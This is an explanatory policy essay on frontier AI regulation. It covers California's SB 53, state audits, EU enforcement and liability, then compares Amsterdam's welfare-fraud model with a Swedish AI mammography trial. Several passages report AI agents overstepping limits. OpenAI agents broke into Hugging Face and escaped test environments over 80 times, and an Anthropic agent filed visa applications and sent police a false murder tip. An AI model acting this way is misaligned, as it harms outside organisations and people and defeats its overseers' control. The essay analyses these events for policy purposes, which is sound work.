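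Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. He had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. The main duties in SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power.

| Duty | What the company must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow what it has published | The company decides what to promise |
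| Honesty | Avoid misleading statements about its compliance | A company that says little has little to get wrong |
| Incident reports | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees who report serious dangers | Only some employees qualify |

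The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It therefore does not cover a biased hiring tool, however many applicants the tool wrongly rejects.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. For a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. It would be an even smaller share for the largest developers, so they probably have more to fear from bad publicity.

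### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The law's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which called it "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to choose safeguards and publish the evidence for those safeguards. Officials then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the findings to write better rules later. This is meant to ease the evidence dilemma between acting too early and too late.

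The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, examined the law a year after it passed. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues call it "a critical first step" but say California still needs more ways to evaluate models and check companies' assessments. The state also has to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and to plan for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve faster than anyone can regulate them. Even basic questions, such as how detailed a framework should be, are unsettled.

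Critics think the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance, so officials have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and their own suspicions. Yet late amendments reduced the range of employees the law protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer who sees a missed test but isn't protected has a good reason to stay silent.

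Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It raises the question of whether disclosure rules are enough for catastrophic risks, and those rules faced their first big test in the law's first year.

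### The break-in that nobody had to report

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no California rule required OpenAI to disclose it, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI did so voluntarily. SB 53's clause on loss of control did not apply because nobody was killed or injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

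In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in but would probably miss some other incidents. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Neither action had much effect, but Anthropic told the governments concerned only months later. The White House then ordered frontier companies to immediately disclose every known incident of this kind.

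A new California bill, the Assure Act, would go further than OpenAI's request. It would extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, and place third-party auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Outside audits in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied much of California's design, including the $500 million threshold for the fullest duties. The laws differ mainly in who checks the company.

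| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Its shorter reporting deadline should help officials respond while an incident is still under way but, like officials in California, they will depend on the company to recognise and report it.

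Illinois also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the audit results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The publication rules avoid the main problem with the White House accord, which requires an auditor but not a published result. The Illinois law also covers every large frontier developer, whereas New York City's hiring law lets employers decide whether it applies to their tools.

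An audit against a company's own framework, though, can only check whether the company did what it promised. If a developer promises just to "consider" delaying a dangerous model, it can consider a delay, release the model anyway and still pass. A yearly audit may also come too late. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so an auditor who visited in August would have checked the older model and had to wait a year to examine the newer one in use.

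The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audits, compares them with financial audits. An accounting firm has its reputation to lose, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop the firm from approving those accounts, which makes the example less reassuring.

California has started preparing for AI audits but does not require them. In 2026 it created a register of AI auditors and told a state agency to develop standards for them. Unregistered people may not offer or carry out AI audits, which should keep out the least competent firms. But the state will have to define "audit" carefully, or the rule could also stop uninvited tests like the ones that exposed errors in face-analysis software. Virginia is studying a licensing system.

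None of the three states' reporting rules specifies what investigation should follow an incident or what evidence the company must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*. If a developer reported an agent's escape from its test environment and then deleted the agent's records to save storage space, officials would know about the escape but might never learn which safeguard failed.

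The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is persuasive for rules on test methods, which quickly become outdated. It is weaker for rules on preserving evidence or naming a person who can stop a release, since neither depends on the latest model.

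### What the European Union can do

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, help companies that build on their models understand them, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrections under Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the Act. Corrections can include restricting a model or withdrawing it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

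Most companies plan to show compliance through a voluntary code of practice. The Commission presumes that companies following the code meet the matching parts of the Act. The code covers transparency, copyright and safety, but it leaves many judgements to the company. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. When the model refused a request, OpenAI counted the refusal as completing the task, assuming that the model could have done it.

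Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. If the danger threshold is 50%, the choice of method determines whether the company needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI chose the more cautious method, counting refusals as successes, but another developer could choose the other, and the two scores would not be comparable.

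Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would then explain its choices in the same place, and officials could see which companies had made unusual choices. The list would not tell developers what to choose, so it would help most if the Office were also willing to challenge bad choices. Hungary has suggested the stronger measure of placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies.

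The EU's strictest rules for everyday systems will come later. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, along with many systems used in welfare, education and policing. Their providers will have to manage risks, test for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028.

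### The complaint about OpenAI's missing assessments

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the first complaint, made in February 2026 about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models at that level, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

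OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said it did not look ambiguous to him.

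The complaint of September 2026 is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. The framework committed it to assess each new model for four dangers:

- attacks on computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control over the model

OpenAI would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, which would determine the safeguards. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

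OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. That answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, "critical", but not for loss of control, for which the Preparedness Framework has no category. OpenAI may have assessed that risk privately, but its published reports gave no tier for it, even though its agents had broken out of a test environment less than two months before Astra's release.

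The maximum fine would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately (3 releases × 4 dangers). No court has decided which method is right.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced a penalty for either complaint. His office told *Fortune* in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. It did open a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI received a subpoena at the end of September.

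### Would companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. If one developer promises ten safety tests for each model and completes eight, while another promises three and completes all three, only the first has broken the law, even though it did more testing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes the minimum under SB 53 as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

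OpenAI's conduct only partly supports this worry. Its defence in February depended on ambiguous wording, and a company that expects to need such a defence has little reason to write clearly. But in May OpenAI made a more specific promise about loss of control than its voluntary framework contained, probably because the EU's code of practice calls for companies to assess the same four dangers. If so, a legal minimum made OpenAI promise more, although it apparently did not keep the promise.

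Anthropic's weaker pledge on pausing development is also hard to interpret. The company announced it in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, but it had already loosened the pledge in 2025 and gave competition as its main reason.

Researchers could test the incentive properly by scoring how specific the commitments are in frameworks from before and after January 2026. Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria would be a good basis for the scores. Developers below the $500 million threshold could serve as a comparison group, though they are few and differ from the largest companies in other ways.

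Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to leave out commitments by requiring each framework to name, for example, a danger threshold, the test for it, the safeguard and the person who can block a release. Companies could still choose a high threshold, but they could no longer avoid liability by omitting it. The Illinois audits would also become more useful because auditors would have specific commitments to check.

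### Consumer-protection law

Governments can also use older laws. On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

California claims that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that the agents were already misusing other organisations' resources, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says the suit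 singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims. At least eight other states had already sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users, including children.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is investigating the industry more widely. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing *The Guardian*, says the inquiry covers the dangers that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers poses to consumers' digital security. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives,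 according to Axios.

The FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The deception rule has the same weakness as SB 53, because a company can lower its legal risk by claiming less about safety. The unfairness rule and California's nuisance claim avoid this weakness because they can apply even when a company has promised nothing.

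These laws have drawbacks for AI. They are very general, so a developer may not know what a court expects until it has lost a case. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order first, then seek fines if the company breaks it. An agency that protects consumers may also struggle with a case like Hugging Face, where the immediate victim was another company and OpenAI's paying customers lost nothing.

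### What anyone has measured so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and most of the evidence is about documents. The table arranges this evidence by stage of the outcome chain.

| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Companies have published frameworks, including OpenAI's new one in May 2026 | An official list of who has met each duty |
| Conduct | Two complaints that OpenAI did not follow its frameworks | An official finding on either complaint |
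| System | OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July | A test of whether the law led to safer models |
| Harm | More than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's tests | The severity of each, and the trend over time |

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted the figure of 80 to the attorney general's office. An investigation with subpoenas therefore produced a number that the reporting system had not made public. OpenAI says most of the cases of misalignment it has identified were minor. The figure is also hard to interpret without the number of tests.

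California has not yet published how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 requires yearly anonymised summaries from 2027. A rise in reports will not necessarily mean that accidents have increased. No fine under the law has become public. Companies may be complying, officials may not have detected violations, or cases may still be in progress.

Regulation may also affect when people get new models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report listed by GovAI, notes that companies have sometimes released models there late or not at all. A delay disadvantages users, but it may prevent some harm if developers find faults elsewhere first. Estimating how much of the delay is due to regulation requires comparing it with delays that have commercial causes.

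### Liability instead of disclosure

Making developers pay for the damage they cause is another way to change their behavior. Under negligence, the usual rule, a victim has to prove that the developer took too little care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm it causes, however careful it was. Kahn compares the developer to a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts. He reports that strict liability is gaining support as AI incidents multiply. California lawmakers dropped liability provisions before passing SB 53, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

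Strict liability is attractive because it doesn't depend on promises or on regulators knowing the right safeguard. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The safeguard is worth buying because it reduces the expected damage by $50 million. Under SB 53, the developer risks at most $1 million for leaving it out, and only if it had promised to use it. Under strict liability, using the safeguard would save the developer $50 million in expected compensation. The developer would also have a reason to look for dangers that no framework mentions. Strict liability would also give a claim to victims who were never the developer's customers and so could not protect themselves by reading its disclosures.

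But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer in this example is worth only $1 billion, it would go bankrupt after the disaster and leave most of the damage unpaid. The safeguard would then save it $10 million in expected losses (1% of $1 billion), which is less than the $20 million cost. Strict liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, the ones SB 53 was written to prevent. Compulsory insurance could help, because insurers would charge careless developers more. However, insurers would need data on rare disasters to set a price, and would probably limit how much they covered.

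Kahn mentions other possible drawbacks of strict liability. It could discourage developers from publishing models that anyone can download, since they could not control how people used them. It might also lead AI companies to compete with their own customers. For example, a developer that had to pay for discrimination by every hiring tool built on its model might prefer to sell its own tool, which it could monitor. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by making whoever controls a particular risk pay for the resulting harm, though with downloadable models that person may be hard to find or unable to pay.

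Liability also does little if victims cannot prove what caused their harm. A rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her, and a hospital may not be able to trace a cyberattack to a particular model. Even strict liability requires proof that the defendant's system caused the harm. Incident reports, preserved records and audits could supply that proof, so liability would be weaker if it replaced disclosure.

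The better case is for using both liability and advance regulation, each for different harms. Liability suits damage that is traceable and small enough for the company to pay for, such as the cost of repairing a hacked computer system. Compensation for a mass-casualty attack would come too late and might never be paid, so governments need the power to inspect and restrict models beforehand. The EU now has that power over general-purpose models, while SB 53 mainly lets California penalise developers for breaking their own rules.

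## What happened where many measures were applied to one system?

Most studies of AI safeguards examine one measure at a time, such as a label, an audit or a law. Organisations usually combine several, but few publish the combined results. Two exceptions are Amsterdam's welfare department, which built a model to choose which applications to investigate, and a Swedish breast-screening programme, which used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan.

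### Why Amsterdam was careful

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The applicant may also wait longer for money they need. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group.

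In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's decision about whom to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Most of them were migrants or migrants' children. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

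### The measures Amsterdam combined

| Measure | What the city did | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Chose a model that scores 15 characteristics separately, then adds up the scores | The calculation behind each score is still hard to follow |
| Choice of data | Left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins such as postcodes | Other characteristics can still be more common in one group |
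| Bias tests | Compared wrongful flags across groups, for both the model and caseworkers | Employees decided which flags were wrongful |
| Outside advice | Consulted academics, a data-protection commission and the consulting firm Deloitte | They could advise but not stop the project |
| Consultation | Presented the plan to the Participation Council, a group of welfare recipients and advocates | The city could overrule the group |
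| Human checks | Had one employee check each flag, another investigate and a third decide | Employees may trust the model too much |
| Limited pilot | Ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model | Real applicants could face an unnecessary investigation |

The city also completed a human-rights assessment, trained staff not to trust the model too readily, and described the model in the public Algorithm Register. Before the pilot had produced any results, the entry, *Researchworthiness*, stated that the model chose cases better than staff did.

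The model was easier to explain than most, but in *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) doubt that this would have helped an applicant much. An official could see how much each characteristic added to a score, but could give only a statistical explanation of why it did. The city also did not make clear why it had not considered a simpler system based on written rules.

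Welfare recipients, through the Participation Council, seem to have changed the design more than the other advisers did. Deloitte and the data-protection bodies approved the project. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, recalled that the group had wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age, but still advised it in March 2022 to abandon the model. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead despite this advice.

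### Four ways to measure the same bias

A bias test requires a definition of equal treatment, and many exist. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* calculated four measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
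| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | What share of people who need no investigation does it wrongly flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse. But the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

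The measures disagree partly because the groups differed in how many applications reviewers thought deserved investigation. The figures imply that this share was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If p is that share, the measures are related as follows:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate) × share of real problems caught

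Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants in group A and 40 of every 100 in group B have a real problem. The model catches half of these in each group, and a third of its flags are wrong in each. In group A it correctly flags 10 people and wrongly flags 5 of the 80 with no problem, or 6%. In group B it correctly flags 20 and wrongly flags 10 of the 60 with no problem, or 17%. The flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet an innocent person in group B is much more likely to face an investigation. The city could reduce group B's wrongful flags to 5, but then only a fifth of its flags would be wrong, compared with a third in group A. Unless a model makes no mistakes, it cannot equalise all these measures when the groups have different rates of real problems.

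Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but the measure divides the number of wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people who do need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

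### How the bias changed direction

The city first tested the model on past applications, and experts rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system. The table shows which groups each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
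| Original model | Non-Dutch applicants, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men, much as before |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants with a real problem and more to those without one, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This largely removed the gap, and in internal tests the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

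The correction widened other gaps. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might treat migrant women unfairly even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

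During the pilot in spring and summer 2023, the bias changed direction. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and investigators found real problems in about the same share of cases as before. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging people was too low. More than half of the training examples had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the number of flags, but the reversal in bias is harder to explain.

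The city's account is more favourable. Its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives and seemingly better performance than under the old method, but could not establish whether the model discriminated. The journalists' account is better supported because Lighthouse Reports published both the city's figures and its own calculations. But the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

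The city's uncertainty about discrimination is easier to defend. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the same relative gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant. A pilot of 1,600 people was therefore barely big enough to answer one of the main questions the city had set for it.

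Several safeguards also shared a weakness, because the training data, the bias tests and the correction all depended on employees' judgement of which applications deserved investigation. The city admitted that this judgement was subjective. If investigators had looked harder for problems in one group, they would have found more. The model would have learned to flag that group, and a bias test based on similar judgements would have counted many of those flags as correct.

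### Did the approach fail?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council, which had learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch, agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

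Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents this as a failure despite the city's efforts, and the city did fail to build a fair and useful model. But the last safeguard worked. The city measured the results, and someone with the authority to stop the model did so before it could affect every future applicant. Companies would do well to do the same when a model proves faulty, even if they have already announced its launch.

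The safeguard could have worked sooner. The city could have tested the corrected model on new applications without consequences for the applicants, as it had with the original. That would probably have revealed the problem without exposing anyone to a needless investigation. The Participation Council had also recommended stopping 20 months earlier, partly because it feared discrimination.

After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants, so the welfare system was still not fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that this decision also had consequences. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. Without that report, nobody can say whether ending the project reduced harm or by how much.

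De Zwart objects more to the model's purpose than to its quality. He suggests using an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied. That model would also make mistakes, but a wrongly chosen person might get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator. Fairness researcher Hilde Weerts likewise says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing discrimination requires addressing its deeper causes, which adjusting a finished model does not do.

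### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray used to look for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared this practice with AI-supported screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other.

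In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer. The table combines results from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the medical reference service epocrates, and an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

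| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all known cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Usual level |

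The AI arrangement found more cancers without raising more false alarms, which affected about 1.5% of women without cancer in each group. It also cut the reading work by 44%, so if every scan had at least one reader, only about one in eight had a second.

Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are closer to the harm that screening is meant to prevent. They include tumours that radiologists missed and some that grew quickly after a clear scan. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, with roughly 82 cancers compared with 93 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth.

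The researchers designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that the AI arrangement was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance, and it met that standard. Because the arrangement took much less of radiologists' time, a result no worse than standard reading would already have been useful.

Some of the higher sensitivity may come from detecting slow-growing cancers that would never have made a woman ill, which protects no one. The expert panel thinks this is not the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) also reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers with AI. These results are encouraging, but the trial did not establish whether fewer women died.

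### What the trial can and cannot separate

The researchers assigned women at random and screened both groups over the same period, so the higher detection rate was very probably due to the AI arrangement rather than to differences between the women or a change in equipment. Amsterdam's pilot had no comparison group, so a change in who applied for welfare, for example, could have affected its results.

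The trial's randomisation cannot show which part of the arrangement helped, because the software both chose the number of readers and helped them find cancers, and the trial always used these functions together. Radiologists may also have looked more carefully at a scan once they knew it had a high score. Separating the effects of the two functions would take four groups, using both functions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

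| | Two readers for every scan | Number of readers based on risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help with finding cancers | Standard screening | Choice of readers only |
| AI help with finding cancers | AI help only | The arrangement in the trial |

The Swedish trial compared the top-left group with the bottom-right one. Testing all four groups would need more women, especially to learn whether the two jobs work better together than expected from their separate effects. A hospital that wants to adopt the whole arrangement does not need this information, but one that wants only part of it cannot assume the same benefit.

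*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which software acted as an extra reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. This worked better than conventional reading, so AI can apparently help even without influencing how radiologists look at a scan. But adding a third reader does not reduce the amount of reading the radiologists have to do.

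The result also comes from one version of the software, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed (44.5% and 45.0%). An update can therefore improve one result without changing another, so hospitals need to keep checking the software's performance after updating it.

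### Why one case gave a clearer answer

| | Amsterdam | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Fair and useful investigations, which people define differently | Cancers found or missed |
| How anyone knows the right answer | An employee's judgement | Medical diagnosis, including cancers that appear later |
| Comparison | Caseworkers' earlier results | A random group at the same time |
| Chance to stop | An official could end the pilot | The researchers checked safety partway through |
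| Cost and benefit | About €535,000, with no lasting use | 44% less reading, plus the cost of a large trial |

The second row probably shows the most important difference. A woman whose cancer the radiologists missed may return with symptoms, and her diagnosis then counts against the screening. An applicant whom Smart Check wrongly cleared might never be noticed, and an investigator's opinion decided whether a flag was right. More bias tests could not have made up for unreliable information about which applicants Smart Check had judged correctly.

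The people affected by the two systems also had different interests. Women attend screening to have cancer found, so they and the radiologists want the same thing. Welfare applicants gain little from being investigated efficiently. Both cases fit Mittelstadt's argument that ethical principles work better where professionals and the people they serve share an aim.

Both projects could be stopped early. In Sweden, the decision point was a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that AI-supported screening had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women by then, compared with 5.1 with standard reading. The researchers treated this as evidence that AI had not made detection worse, but waited for the full results before judging whether it missed fewer cancers.

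### What carries over to general-purpose models

Developers of chatbots and AI agents can likewise measure existing practice before replacing it, test a corrected model on new cases, and decide in advance which result would make them stop. They can also compare safeguards without leaving anyone unprotected, as in Sweden, where every woman in the comparison group had the usual two readers. A developer could keep its current filters for all users and add a new monitor for a random half of accounts.

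Reviewers could read a random sample of conversations from both groups to find out what the monitor missed. This would work for fairly common harms, such as bad medical advice, but the worst kinds of misuse are too rare to count this way.

Amsterdam also let outsiders test a system without giving them private data. Lighthouse Reports sent the city its test code, and the city ran it on applicants' records and returned only totals. AI developers could do the same for auditors who need results from confidential conversations. The auditor still has to trust the figures, though, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Letting a second outsider watch the tests run would reduce that problem.

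Other features of the Swedish trial are much harder to copy. Doctors largely agree on what counts as a breast cancer, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single outcome that covers them all. Attackers also study a safeguard and look for ways round it, which tumours do not do, so a good trial result could become outdated even if the developer changed nothing.

Trials can also take too long. Nearly five years passed between the first woman joining the trial and the publication of the results on interval cancers. Frontier developers now replace their main models within months, so a model would be out of use before a trial that long ended. Developers could instead run shorter trials of safeguards they expect to keep across several models, then repeat a smaller test after each update.

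Both projects could also be stopped by returning to the old way of working. A developer can similarly withdraw a model or restore an earlier version, unless it has published the weights.
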